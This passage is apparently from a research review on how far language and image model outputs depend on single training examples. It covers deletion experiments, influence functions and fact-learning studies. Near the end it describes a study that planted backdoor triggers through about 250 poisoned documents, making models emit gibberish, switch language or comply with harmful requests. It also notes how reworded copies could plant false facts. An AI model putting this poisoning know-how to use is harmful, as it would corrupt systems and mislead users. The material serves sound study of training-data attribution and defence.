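| CIFAR-100 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

The 89% in the last row is a share of 1,462 test images, a small minority that Feldman and Zhang selected because at least one training image had a large effect on each. A drop of 15 points in the chance of a correct answer also leaves many answers unchanged. The row therefore doesn't show that 89% of predictions rest on one image.

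Feldman and Zhang confirmed that some CIFAR-100 test images depend on particular training images. They deleted all the high-influence training images together, at most 1,015 of the 50,000, and retrained 100 times. Accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4% on the 888 influenced test images, but only from 76.1% to 73.5% on the whole test set, and nearly all of that smaller loss came from the 888. Some of these cases are artifacts of how people assembled the dataset, since influences above 0.4 almost always involved near-duplicates or photographs from the same series.

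Feldman and Zhang also tried training a network once and then retraining only its last layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster than full retraining, but it found only 38 training images with memorization scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 for full retraining. It missed most of the memorization because that had already happened in the earlier layers.

### The same method on language models

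Zhang and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2021, with whole documents as the training examples. They trained 400 models on each of three corpora: news articles, general web pages and Wikipedia. Each model trained on a random quarter of about two million documents. The memorization score for a document therefore compares about 100 models that trained on it with about 300 that did not.

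Documents that any model could predict well had low scores. The hardest documents, many of them badly formatted or in foreign languages, also had low scores, because even the models that trained on them couldn't learn them. A low score can therefore mean that the rest of the corpus covers the same material, or that the model never learned the document. Documents of intermediate difficulty had the highest scores. News reports of specific events often had fairly high scores, such as 0.28 for a story about a Texas school that withdrew a student's suspension.

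These scores probably overstate how much ordinary language models depend on single documents. Zhang and colleagues trained each model for 60 passes over its data, and the models began to overfit after about five. By the end, the news models correctly predicted 48% of tokens in their training articles and 31% in new ones. Developers who train on very large corpora usually make far fewer passes.

The memorization score also measures how well a model reproduces a document, while users care about answers to questions. Zhang and colleagues extended their method to measure a document's influence on other text, including text that a model generates, using the same 400 models. But training 400 models is feasible when each has 112 million parameters, and not when each is the size of today's commercial models.

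### How many deletions change a prediction

To find out how many training examples a prediction depends on, researchers have to delete examples in groups, because scoring each example separately doesn't show this. There are far too many possible groups to test them all.

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, found a way to search these combinations. They estimated the data support size of predictions on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. A prediction counted as changed if the retrained models misclassified the image on average. The procedure had five steps:

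1. They trained 300,000 small networks, each on a random half of the training images. This was possible because each network took only 17 seconds on one processor.
2. For a given test image, they recorded each network's margin, which is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for any wrong class. A positive margin means a correct prediction.
3. They fitted a linear formula, called a datamodel, that predicts the margin from the list of images in the training subset: $\text{margin}(S) \approx \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i$. The weight $\theta_i$ is the estimated contribution of image $i$.
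4. They deleted the 10 images with the largest weights, then the top 20, the top 40 and so on, and retrained each time. From the measured margins they estimated how many deletions would bring the margin to zero, and added 20% to be safe.
5. They retrained several models without that set to check that the models really did misclassify the image.

A sum of separate weights can handle redundancy. Suppose the margin for "Leeds" is +1 if at least one of the two identical documents is present, and −1 if both are missing. The best-fitting formula on random halves has a weight of 1 for each document and a $\theta_0$ of −0.5. It predicts a margin of 1.5 with both documents, 0.5 with one and −0.5 with neither. These values are inaccurate, but their signs are right, so the formula correctly predicts that the answer changes only when both documents are deleted.

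In the real experiments, the formula's predicted effects also correlated well with the measured ones, at 0.96 across deleted sets of 10 to 1,280 images.

For each of 300 randomly chosen test images, Ilyas and colleagues estimated the data support, which is the smallest set of training examples whose deletion causes the model to misclassify the image. For over 90% of the images, retraining without the estimated set did cause misclassification. The estimated sizes are upper limits, because the search might have missed a smaller set that also works.

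For 20% of the test images, the estimated support was under 40 training images, or 0.08% of the training set. For more than a quarter it was under 100, and for about half it was 250 or fewer (under 200, according to the paper's introduction). These deletions work only because the search picks images that matter for one prediction. Networks trained on a random half of the data, without the other 25,000 images, still reached about 90% accuracy.

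The estimate also depends on the quality of the search, since a poor search method can make a prediction look much sturdier than it is. When Ilyas and colleagues guided the search with other methods, the best of them needed more than 600 deletions per test image to change 20% of the predictions.

Mislabeling training images had a larger effect than deleting them. Mislabeling 35 chosen images was enough to change half of the predictions. The Leeds tally is also more sensitive to switches than to deletions, because switching a document to the rival town lowers one count and raises the other. Changing that answer takes 161 deletions but only 81 switches.

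The search started at 10 deletions, so these results provide little evidence about how many predictions depend on exactly one image. CIFAR-10 also has thousands of training images in each class. A model can therefore learn to recognize a horse from many examples, whereas a minor painter's birthplace may appear on only one page in a language model's training data.

### The fewest deletions that flip a text classifier

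Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, looked for small sets of training examples that a model's answer depended on. The models assigned one of two labels to a review, essay or tweet, and each training example was one such text.

The researchers used an influence function to estimate how far deleting each example would move the predicted probability, which avoided training thousands of models. Starting with the most influential example, they added up these estimates until the total was enough to change the predicted label. They then searched those examples for a smaller set that would also be enough, and retrained the model without it to see whether the prediction flipped.

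The classifiers received each text either as word counts or as numerical features from BERT, an older language model. Results for the two versions, with word counts first, were:

| Task | Predictions that flipped after retraining | Average size of the sets found |
|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 78% / 72% | 151 / 303 |
| Essay grades | 11% / 8% | 134 / 135 |
| Emotions | 91% / 71% | 345 / 327 |
| Hate speech | 60% / 44% | 415 / 239 |
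| Tweet sentiment | 91% / 68% | 177 / 569 |

Many sets were smaller than average, and for many test texts, removing a few dozen training examples was enough to change the prediction. In one case, removing a single example was enough. The classifier had wrongly labeled a favorable movie review as negative, and Yang and colleagues found that this prediction depended on one negative training review, which called a different film "an overstylized pureed melange of sex psychology drugs and philosophy". Both reviews mentioned sex and drugs, but they had little else in common.

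Yang and colleagues suggest that people could use such sets to contest automated decisions. For example, a student who gets a poor grade from an automated essay marker could object that the grade depends on a few mislabeled training essays.

They also compared the number of deletions needed to flip a prediction with the classifier's predicted probability. Confident predictions generally took more deletions to flip, but there were many exceptions in which removing a small set of examples changed a moderately or highly confident prediction. A high probability is therefore only weak evidence of broad support in the training data.

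All of these classifiers were regularized logistic regressions, which are much simpler than language models. They compute a weighted sum of a text's features, and training penalizes large weights. Training has a single best solution, so the random seed doesn't affect the result, and influence functions are most accurate here. The penalty also makes these models stable in Bousquet and Elisseeff's sense. But a stable model can still change the label it gives a text after one training example is deleted, if the predicted probability was close to the threshold.

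Yang and colleagues caution that removing any one of several different sets of training examples may flip a prediction, so finding one small set doesn't identify the only examples behind the answer. They also caution that a failed search doesn't prove the answer is robust.

### Deleting an artist without retraining

Developers can avoid retraining by designing a model so that parts of it can be removed. In *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024), Dai and Gifford did this for diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They reported a larger set of experiments in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (*Nature Communications*, August 2026).

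Dai and Gifford's model is an ensemble, a group of separately trained diffusion models whose predictions are averaged at each step. Each component trains on a different part of the data. With four components and six artists, for example, each artist's work can go to a different pair of components. To delete an artist, they switch off the two components that trained on that artist's work. At least one remaining component has trained on each other artist's work, because no two artists share the same pair.

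The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of components. There are 705,432 ways to choose half of 22 components, so 22 training runs can replace hundreds of thousands. After switching off the relevant components, Dai and Gifford generate the image again from the same starting noise and prompt.

Researchers delete each unit of the training data in turn, where a unit is one image, all the images of one person, or all the works of one artist. The largest change that any deletion causes in an image is that image's counterfactual radius. If the radius is small, no single unit was necessary for the image.

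Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on sets of 256 to 162,770 images from seven public collections. The average radius fell as the training set grew, whether they measured the change in pixels or with a model that compares what images depict. Training-set size explained 85% of the variation in the pixel measure and 59% in the content measure. The radius fell for single images, people and artists.

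In one case, an ensemble trained on 1,336 artworks generated a picture that most resembled a training image of a painting credited to Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Deleting Campin's work from the training set changed the picture considerably. An ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks generated a picture that most resembled a landscape by Thomas Jones, but deleting all of Jones's work left the picture largely unchanged. Similarity to a training image was therefore a less reliable sign of that image's influence in the larger collection.

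One objection to the main result is that a single image is a much larger share of 256 images than of 162,770, so its deletion should matter more. To test this, Dai and Gifford divided a collection of digits into 96 units and varied the number of images in each, so that every deletion removed the same share of the data. The radius still fell, and it also fell when they gave small and large training sets the same number of passes.

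Averaging over an ensemble might also dilute what one component learned from a single image. To test this, Dai and Gifford trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models from scratch, deleting one image at a time from sets of 256 and 1,024 digits. The radius was again smaller for the larger set, which is good evidence that the fall in radius isn't just a product of the ensemble, though only at a very small scale.

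Of 3,731 images from an ensemble that drew digits in pure black and white, 14 stayed identical, pixel for pixel, no matter which group of training images was deleted. Each group contained about 316 images, according to the 2024 paper.

A small radius doesn't show that an image has broad support, because every test deleted only one unit at a time. Dai and Gifford think the radius shrinks as the collection grows because more images share the same useful features, but their method can't distinguish two redundant sources from two thousand.

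Some outputs may also be exceptions to the average. Dai and Gifford note that earlier researchers extracted near-identical copies of training images from commercial-scale models trained on around a billion images, at a rate of about one in a million. Such a copy could still depend on a single source, even though most of the model's output doesn't.

### From images to language models

Dai and Gifford conjecture that other kinds of models behave the same way, since redundancy is a property of the data. They didn't test language models, and Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology news site, cautioned that the findings don't automatically apply to them.

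One reason to expect image and language models to respond differently to deletions is that images can change gradually. If a deletion slightly alters the shading of a face, most viewers won't notice. But a birthplace is either Leeds or some other town, and a small shift in a language model's probabilities can replace one with the other.

The second reason is that more data doesn't always add redundancy. An image generator can learn about faces in general from a new portrait, so it depends less on any other portrait. But if only one web page in a corpus gives a minor painter's birthplace, that page may still be the only source after the corpus grows a thousandfold, because pages on other subjects add no evidence about it. The fall that Dai and Gifford measured is therefore a better guide to a language model's grammar, style and common knowledge than to its rare facts.

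### Seed noise

Retraining a model with a different random seed can change its output more than deleting one example does, which complicates most of these comparisons. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) found that the true effect of a deletion varies from run to run with the random starting weights and the makeup of training batches. It recommends checking how much an effect varies before trusting it.

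Suppose an image classifier labels a certain photograph correctly in half of its training runs. Two runs on the same data will then disagree about the photograph half the time. If deleting a training example lowers the chance of a correct label by 15 percentage points, comparing one run with the example to one without it can't reveal the effect. About 90 runs of each kind would be needed for the difference to be twice its standard error.

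One way to reduce the noise is to keep the random choices the same. When Dai and Gifford compared their ensembles with retrained models in 2024, they gave every retrained model the same starting weights and the same batches. They replaced the deleted image with a black square. This makes the comparison fairer, but the measured effect could differ under another set of random choices.

Estimates that avoid retraining have a similar problem. *f-INE* (2025) reports that three widely used methods, including influence functions, gave inconsistent scores when only the order of the training data changed.

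Most of the experiments above average over many models to reduce seed noise. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that an average can hide important effects. They treat each trained model as a random draw from the models that the same data could produce. They then define an example's influence as the difference between the distribution of outputs across runs with the example and the distribution across runs without it.

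Suppose every training run on the full corpus gives "Leeds" a probability of 0.60. Without one of the documents, half of the runs give it 0.95 and the other half give it 0.25. The average is still 0.60, so the leave-one-out effect is zero. But "Leeds" may no longer be the model's preferred answer in the runs that give it 0.25.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose several ways to measure such a difference:

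- Mean influence is the change in the average, which is 0 here.
- Variance influence is the change in the spread. Here the variance rises from 0 to about 0.12.
- Wasserstein influence measures how far the outputs would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Here every run moves by 0.35, so the distance is 0.35.

Which example is most influential can depend on how influence is measured. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained small networks to fit a curve through a set of points. Deleting one point changed the average prediction the most. Deleting another changed the average only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs, and that point had the largest Wasserstein influence. They also found handwritten digits whose removal changed the variance a lot but the average very little, and confirmed this by retraining.

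Estimating a distribution by retraining would take even more runs than estimating an average. Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead start with several models trained on the full data. For each one, they use unrolled differentiation to calculate how its final weights would have changed if the example had counted slightly less at every training step. This approximates the model that training without the example would have produced. In a test on a dataset about concrete, the approximate models matched retrained ones better than the original models did.

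Even a perfect estimate of this kind describes the models that a training procedure tends to produce, but a chatbot's user is using only one of them. In the Leeds example, a developer who trained without the document would have had an even chance of releasing a model more confident about Leeds than before.

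## Experiments that add or remove the documents behind a fact

The experiments described so far deleted training examples at random or by their estimated effect on a prediction. Researchers who study factual answers can instead find the documents about a fact, remove them from the training data or add more, and check whether the model learns the fact. They can test many facts in one retraining run, which makes the method practical for models with billions of parameters.

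### Replaying a stretch of pretraining

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, worked with OLMo 2, a family of language models whose developers published the training data, its order and snapshots of the weights. Anyone with enough computing power can therefore go back to a snapshot, change the text that came next and train over it again. The researchers did this with versions of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters:

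1. They took facts made up of a subject, a relation and an object, such as France, capital, Paris. The model got a fact right if it ranked the correct object above the other candidates.
2. They selected facts that the model first got right at a particular snapshot and still got right at a set point much later. The second condition makes lucky guesses less likely.
3. In the text between that snapshot and the one before it, they searched for every document that named both the subject and the object.
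4. They replaced those documents with unrelated ones and left the rest of the text in its original order.
5. They trained from the earlier snapshot over the edited text, five times, and compared the results with reruns over the original text.

The edited stretch lasted 500 training steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger one. The replacements made up 0.5–4.7% of the documents in that stretch.

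Accuracy on the selected facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always picks the most common object for each relation. The models had learned many of the facts without any document in that stretch that named both the subject and the object, such as France and Paris. Nadkarni and colleagues then replaced every document that named either the subject or the object, which was 17 to 44% of the text, and accuracy fell to the baseline. Accuracy on all the other facts barely changed, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the drop.

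The result suggests that documents naming only the subject or only the object also help a model learn the fact, perhaps because it can connect several of them. The deletions covered only the last stretch of text before the model got each fact right, so earlier documents may already have brought it close enough to the answer that a little related text was sufficient. Nadkarni and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They also found that only a fraction of the documents naming both subject and object contained enough information to answer the question.

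They also took facts that the model had learned one snapshot later and moved the matching documents into the earlier stretch of training. Accuracy rose well above its original level, but some of the facts remained unlearned, even though the original model had learned all of them by the next snapshot. So a model can fail to learn a fact when the relevant documents are added, and it sometimes learns one even after they are removed.

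### Questions without a simple subject and object

Many exam questions have no pair of names to search for. For these, Nadkarni and colleagues ranked documents by their similarity to the question and its correct answer, then replaced the 1,000 highest-ranking documents per question. They compared two rankings. BM25 is a standard keyword-search score, and DPR compares numerical representations of what the texts mean. The tests were MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and two sets of science questions, OpenBookQA and SciQ. The models' accuracy on the selected questions was:

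| Model and test | Original text | Without top BM25 documents | Without top DPR documents | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MMLU | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% | 26.9% |
| 1B, OpenBookQA | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% | 27.6% |
| 1B, SciQ | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% | 25.0% |
| 7B, MMLU | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% | 26.9% |
| 7B, OpenBookQA | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% | 27.6% |
| 7B, SciQ | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% | 25.0% |

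Removing the documents that keyword search found lowered accuracy more in every row, but accuracy still stayed far above the baseline. In exploratory runs, replacing 2,000 documents per question instead of 1,000 made very little difference. The remaining support was either in earlier text or in documents that don't resemble the question.

The "Original text" column also shows that noise affects the results. The researchers chose questions the model had answered correctly, then trained again from the same weights on the same text in the same order. The rerun models got 10–22% of these questions wrong. Nadkarni and colleagues attribute the variation between reruns to the way training is split across many processors. Some answers are evidently borderline enough to change even when the training data stay the same.

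The same method works on habits that no document states as a fact. Language models resolve a pronoun more accurately when its gender fits the stereotype of the profession it refers to. Nadkarni and colleagues swapped the pronouns' gender in documents that mentioned professions the model was biased about, and the bias shrank in both models. This kind of bias comes from a pattern spread across many documents, and any one of them would have almost no effect on it.

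### Removing facts from one language

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, deleted text from an entire corpus instead of a short stretch of one. They started with a 572-million-parameter model trained on English. They removed sentences about 500 chosen facts, then continued the model's pretraining on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. They tested each fact with one correct answer and four plausible but wrong ones.

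The model could get a fact right in Persian because it had learned the fact from English text. To set those cases aside, Oji and colleagues also looked at Persian accuracy on only the facts that each model got wrong in English:

| Persian training text | Persian text removed | Accuracy in Persian | Accuracy in Persian on facts wrong in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (English model only) | – | 26.0% | 24.1% |
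| Complete | 0% | 46.6% | 32.1% |
| Without sentences naming subject and object | 0.61% | 40.0% | 30.1% |
| Without sentences naming the subject | 8.50% | 32.4% | 24.4% |
| Without random other sentences | 7.79% | 47.2% | 30.1% |

After the sentences that named both subject and object were deleted, accuracy was still 30.1% on facts the model didn't know in English. It fell to the level of a model with no Persian training only when every sentence that mentioned the subject was deleted. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model had learned the facts from neighboring sentences, as when one sentence introduces Einstein and the next mentions Princeton. The random deletions removed nearly as much text and did not lower overall accuracy, so the loss came from the missing content.

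The gap between 30.1% and 24.4% is only about a dozen facts, because each model got roughly 240 of the 500 wrong in English. The column for all facts is firmer evidence. In that column, accuracy fell by 6.6 points after the first kind of deletion and by another 7.6 after the second.

Even after the strictest deletion, the model still got some answers right because their support was in English, so a search of the Persian text alone would have missed it. Of the facts it knew in English, the model got 39.9% right in Persian without having seen the subject's name in any Persian sentence, compared with 27.5% for the model with no Persian training. The correct answers were mostly about famous subjects. Accuracy was close to guessing for subjects that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the English corpus, and 46–51% for those that appeared between 100,000 and 10 million times.

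### How many exposures a fact needs

Inserting facts has an advantage over deleting them, because researchers can invent facts that appear nowhere else. They then know exactly how many times each one appears in the training data.

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, invented 2,048 facts, such as that Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks. They had a language model write 200–300 short documents for each fact, stating or implying it in different settings, including blog posts, advertisements and forum replies. They then mixed these documents into the pretraining data of 360-million-parameter models at different rates. Each appearance of one of these documents during training counts as one exposure. They tested the models on each fact with multiple-choice questions.

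Accuracy rose rapidly over the first 300 or so exposures and leveled off near 1,000. In English, it rose from 34% to 96%. The documents averaged about 20 tokens, so 1,000 exposures total only about 20,000 tokens. Each document appeared several times among those 1,000 exposures, so the model saw fewer than 1,000 different texts.

The shape of this curve helps explain why deletions have uneven effects. A fact with 1,000 exposures could lose several hundred of them with little loss of accuracy, while the same number of deletions would erase a fact with 300. But the curve is an average over many facts, and the threshold for a particular fact could be far from 300. The threshold probably also depends on the model's size and how it is trained.

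Multiple-choice scores can overstate how much a model has learned. Gaber and colleagues built a second set of facts about people with ordinary names, and models that had never seen those facts still answered about 60% of the questions correctly. The researchers suspect overlap with real people or flaws in the questions. A correct answer to one of these questions is therefore weak evidence that the model learned it from any document.

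They also measured how much an exposure in one language helps in another. They fitted a straight line to the results:

$$\text{accuracy in } A = \alpha + \beta_A N_A + \beta_B N_B$$

Here $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the numbers of exposures to a fact in languages $A$ and $B$. The ratio $\beta_B/\beta_A$ is the value of a foreign exposure relative to a native one. For English and Arabic it was 0.9% in the 360-million-parameter model, averaged over both directions, so a hundred Arabic documents helped about as much in English as one English document. In a 7-billion-parameter model the ratio was 5.9%.

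Facts can fail to transfer between languages even when the languages differ only in how their words are encoded. Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two copies of English that used separate sets of token codes, as if every word had two unrelated spellings. Learning a fact in one copy did not measurably help the model with that fact in the other. Two documents can therefore state the same fact without supporting the same answer. This fits Oji and colleagues' finding that only heavily documented English facts carried over to Persian, though both groups used much smaller models than those behind commercial assistants.

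### Why varied wording helps

A model trained many times on one sentence can usually repeat it, but may not be able to use the information in any other way. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on invented facts. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained some models repeatedly on one statement of the fact in two formats, and others on 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact.

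The researchers then asked questions such as whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid with liquid nitrogen in it. A lenient grader accepted any answer that included the relevant fact, while a strict grader required the right conclusion. After training on the repeated statement, lenient scores were 26–28 percentage points higher than strict ones, so the models often recited the fact without reaching the right conclusion. After training on varied examples, the gap was 3–4 points.

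More repetition didn't close the gap. Varied examples containing only recall questions and paraphrases, with no worked applications, reduced it from 27.4 points to 5.4, so the advantage of variety doesn't come only from showing the model how to use the fact.

Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, reproduced part of this in a small, fully controlled setting. They used 100 arbitrary pairs of tokens as facts and placed them inside random sequences generated from ten templates. Each fact appeared in between 10% and 90% of the templates. Small transformers, the type of neural network that language models use, learned to complete each fact perfectly in the templates where it had appeared during training. When a fact had appeared in very few templates, the models sometimes failed to complete it in a new one, and for some kinds of template further training never fixed this.

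A plausible explanation is that when "Arqous" always appears with the same surrounding words, a model can predict "celery" from those words just as well as from the name. Varied contexts leave the name as the only reliable predictor. But models took longer to learn facts that appeared in more templates, and Behnia and colleagues found that an intermediate amount of variety worked best when training time was limited.

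Examples with varied wording can all come from one source. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiment, a language model wrote all 24 examples from a single invented sentence. One person could do the same with a false claim, and a model trained on the resulting text might reason with the claim as fluently as with a fact that 24 people had checked.

### What a single exposure does

If models typically learn a fact after hundreds of exposures, it isn't obvious how any answer could rest on one document. To track what happens after an exposure, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, resumed the pretraining of earlier OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They inserted passages about fictional things, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared once, while others appeared ten times, 100 training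 steps apart, either as exact copies or reworded each time. At each step, the researchers measured the log-probability of key phrases, which is the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to them.

The log-probability jumped soon after each exposure and then sank again. The first exposure produced the largest jump. The jump was largest for the exact wording of the passage, smaller for a paraphrase, and smallest for conclusions that required combining several sentences. With repeated exposures, each jump started from a slightly higher level than the last. On this account, a model learns a fact by accumulating small gains faster than it loses them.

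The losses followed a regular pattern. If $R(t)$ is the share of the gain that remains $t$ steps after its peak, then

$$R(t_2) - R(t_1) \approx -a \,\log\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

where $a$ is the rate of forgetting. Each doubling of the time since the last exposure therefore costs the model about the same share of its original gain, so forgetting is fast at first and slow later.

Exact copies raised the log-probability more than paraphrases did, but their gains usually faded faster, and by the end of the experiment the two were about equal. The advantage of varied wording seems smaller here than O'Neill and colleagues found, but the two groups measured different things. Chang and colleagues tracked the probability of particular phrases, while O'Neill and colleagues asked the model to use the fact.

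The formula implies that a gain eventually fades to nothing. Chang and colleagues infer that a model can learn a fact only if the interval between exposures stays below some maximum. If a page about a minor painter comes up at longer intervals, each gain disappears before the next, and more training of the same kind won't help. This would explain why models do badly on obscure facts. However, Chang and colleagues are extrapolating from invented passages, and they expect the maximum interval to differ between types of fact. *LMEnt* also suggests that when a fact first appears and how documents refer to its subject may matter alongside frequency.

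*Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) reports even weaker results for single exposures late in pretraining. Models learned facts inserted once less well than facts inserted as ten paraphrases. In models from the final stage of pretraining, the log-probability of facts inserted once ended lower than it was before the insertion. Chang and colleagues, however, found that the immediate jump in log-probability was about as large late in pretraining as early on. Both results can be true if later models learn a fact equally well at first but don't retain it.

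These findings make it less likely that a typical answer rests on one passing mention, but they don't rule it out. Averages can hide the few facts that a model does retain from a single mention. A document may also fit so well with what the model has already learned that a small update from it is enough to produce the answer, as in Nadkarni and colleagues' experiments. Deleting that document would then change the answer, even though the document contributed only a little to it.

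### When new training damages other answers

Training on one fact can also change answers about unrelated facts. O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one invented fact, then ten others in sequence, and then tested it on the first. The model answered 8–9% of questions about the first fact correctly when they taught the later facts with repeated statements, compared with 44–48% when they used varied examples. How they taught the first fact made no clear difference.

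A model's answer therefore depends on more than the documents about that fact. The model can lose the answer when a developer trains it on text about something else, even if no one removes those documents. However, this result came from intensive fine-tuning on one fact at a time. Pretraining mixes a fact's documents with billions of others, so one new web page is unlikely to do comparable damage.

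A document can leave a lasting trace in a model without determining any answer that a user would see. In 54 cases, a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact after all the training was over. It still kept a median of 69% of the increase in log-probability that the original training had given to a plain statement of the fact.

### The 250-document poisoning experiment

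An attacker who wants to plant a behavior in a model also needs to know how many exposures it takes. Earlier researchers assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a project by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

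The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. These documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a rare trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise. For the two smaller sizes, they also halved and doubled the amount of clean text. They trained every configuration with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

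The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Its success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly on their percentage of the training data. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest.

The result is slightly at odds with Chang and colleagues' account of forgetting, under which longer gaps between exposures should lead to more forgetting. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on a poisoned document about once every billion tokens, and the 600-million-parameter model, at its standard amount of data, about once every 48 million. One possible explanation is that larger models learn more from each exposure, which Souly and colleagues cite from earlier work and Chang and colleagues also observed.

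Follow-up experiments gave the same result for other behaviors and stages of training. Souly and colleagues trained an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the number of poisoned examples again largely determined whether the attack worked. The same was true when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. For Llama, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

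The figure of 250 may not hold in every setting. The planted behaviors were simple, and more complex ones might need more examples. The pretraining experiments stopped at 13 billion parameters. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Most importantly, Souly and colleagues didn't test whether behavior planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive.

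The experiment also gives a rough data support size for the gibberish. Deleting 150 of the 250 documents would leave 100, which was too few to produce it, so the support size is probably at most 150. By that measure the support is broad, and removing any one document would be unlikely to matter, but all 250 documents came from one source.

### Why a rare trigger differs from a contested claim

The trigger phrase was rare by design. Clean documents contained no evidence about what should follow it, so adding more of them did not train the model to produce anything other than gibberish after it. The result therefore doesn't show that 250 documents can change a model's answer regardless of the question.

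Suppose again that 180 documents give Leeds as the painter's birthplace and 20 give a rival town. An attacker could overturn the answer by adding 161 documents for the rival. If the corpus grows tenfold in the same proportions, 1,800 documents give Leeds and 200 give the rival, so the attacker needs 1,601. But if a trigger appears only in the attacker's documents, those documents make up the whole tally in either corpus.

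Real models don't follow the tally exactly, but Krestnikov's small models came close when the false answers all followed one rule, as an attacker's would. So the number of documents needed to change a common belief should grow with the number that support it. Souly and colleagues didn't test this, because no clean document in their pretraining experiments contradicted the poisoned ones.

Their fine-tuning experiments show how a trigger keeps conflicting examples from competing. The training data contained as many examples of the model refusing harmful requests as of it complying after the trigger. The model learned both behaviors because they applied to different situations. It still refused harmful requests without the trigger, even those containing a similar phrase.

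Obscure facts are more like the trigger than the contested claim, because if no other page names the painter's birthplace, no other page contradicts a false one. The attacker would still have to supply enough exposures for the model to learn the claim. Gaber and colleagues' invented facts, which also had no competition, took hundreds of exposures to learn reliably, so one careless page might not be enough, but a few hundred automatically reworded copies might well be.

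## Influence functions: estimating each example's effect without retraining

Researchers who delete or insert documents must choose them in advance, but for most answers nobody knows which documents matter. An influence function needs only the finished model, so researchers can use it to estimate how much each of millions of documents affected a single answer.

### Deriving the formula

The method comes from robust statistics in the 1970s, and researchers brought it into deep learning in 2017. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, extended it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

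The derivation uses the gradient and the Hessian of the loss. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, that show how the loss changes as that weight increases. The Hessian is a square table of how each slope changes as each weight changes, so it describes curvature. If a model had a single weight, the loss would be a curve, with the gradient as its slope and the Hessian as its second derivative.

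1. Training seeks the weights $\theta^*$ that minimize the average loss, $J(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(x_i, \theta)$. At the minimum, the gradient of $J$ is zero.
2. Now give one example $x$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$. The best weights are those that minimize $J(\theta) + \varepsilon\,\ell(x,\theta)$, so at the new minimum $\nabla J(\theta) + \varepsilon\,\nabla \ell(x,\theta) = 0$.
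3. To find how fast the minimum moves as $\varepsilon$ grows from zero, differentiate that equation with respect to $\varepsilon$. This gives $H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla \ell(x,\theta^*) = 0$, where $H$ is the Hessian of $J$, and therefore $\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla \ell(x,\theta^*)$.
4. Let $f$ be the output of interest, such as the log-probability of an answer. Multiplying the movement of the weights by the gradient of $f$ gives the rate at which the output changes:

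$$I(x) = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(x, \theta^*)$$

Each example already has a weight of $1/n$ in the average. Deleting $x$ therefore means setting $\varepsilon$ to $-1/n$, which changes the output by about $-I(x)/n$.

A very simple model is a single number $\theta$ fitted to the values 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6. If the loss for a value $x$ is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$, the best fit is the mean, 2. The loss gradient for the 6 is $2 - 6 = -4$, and the Hessian is 1. The output is $\theta$, so its gradient is also 1. The influence of the 6 is therefore 4, and the formula predicts that deleting it will change the mean by $-4/5$, or −0.8. The true change is −1.0, because the remaining values are all 1 and the mean falls from 2 to 1.

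| Deleted values | Predicted change in the mean | True change |
|---|---|---|
| The 6 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| One of the 1s | +0.2 | +0.25 |
| All four 1s | +0.8 | +4.0 |

The formula underestimates the effect of deleting the 6 because it uses the curvature of all five values, although only four remain after the deletion. For a mean of $n$ values, the true change is $n/(n-1)$ times the prediction, so with a million values the error is negligible.

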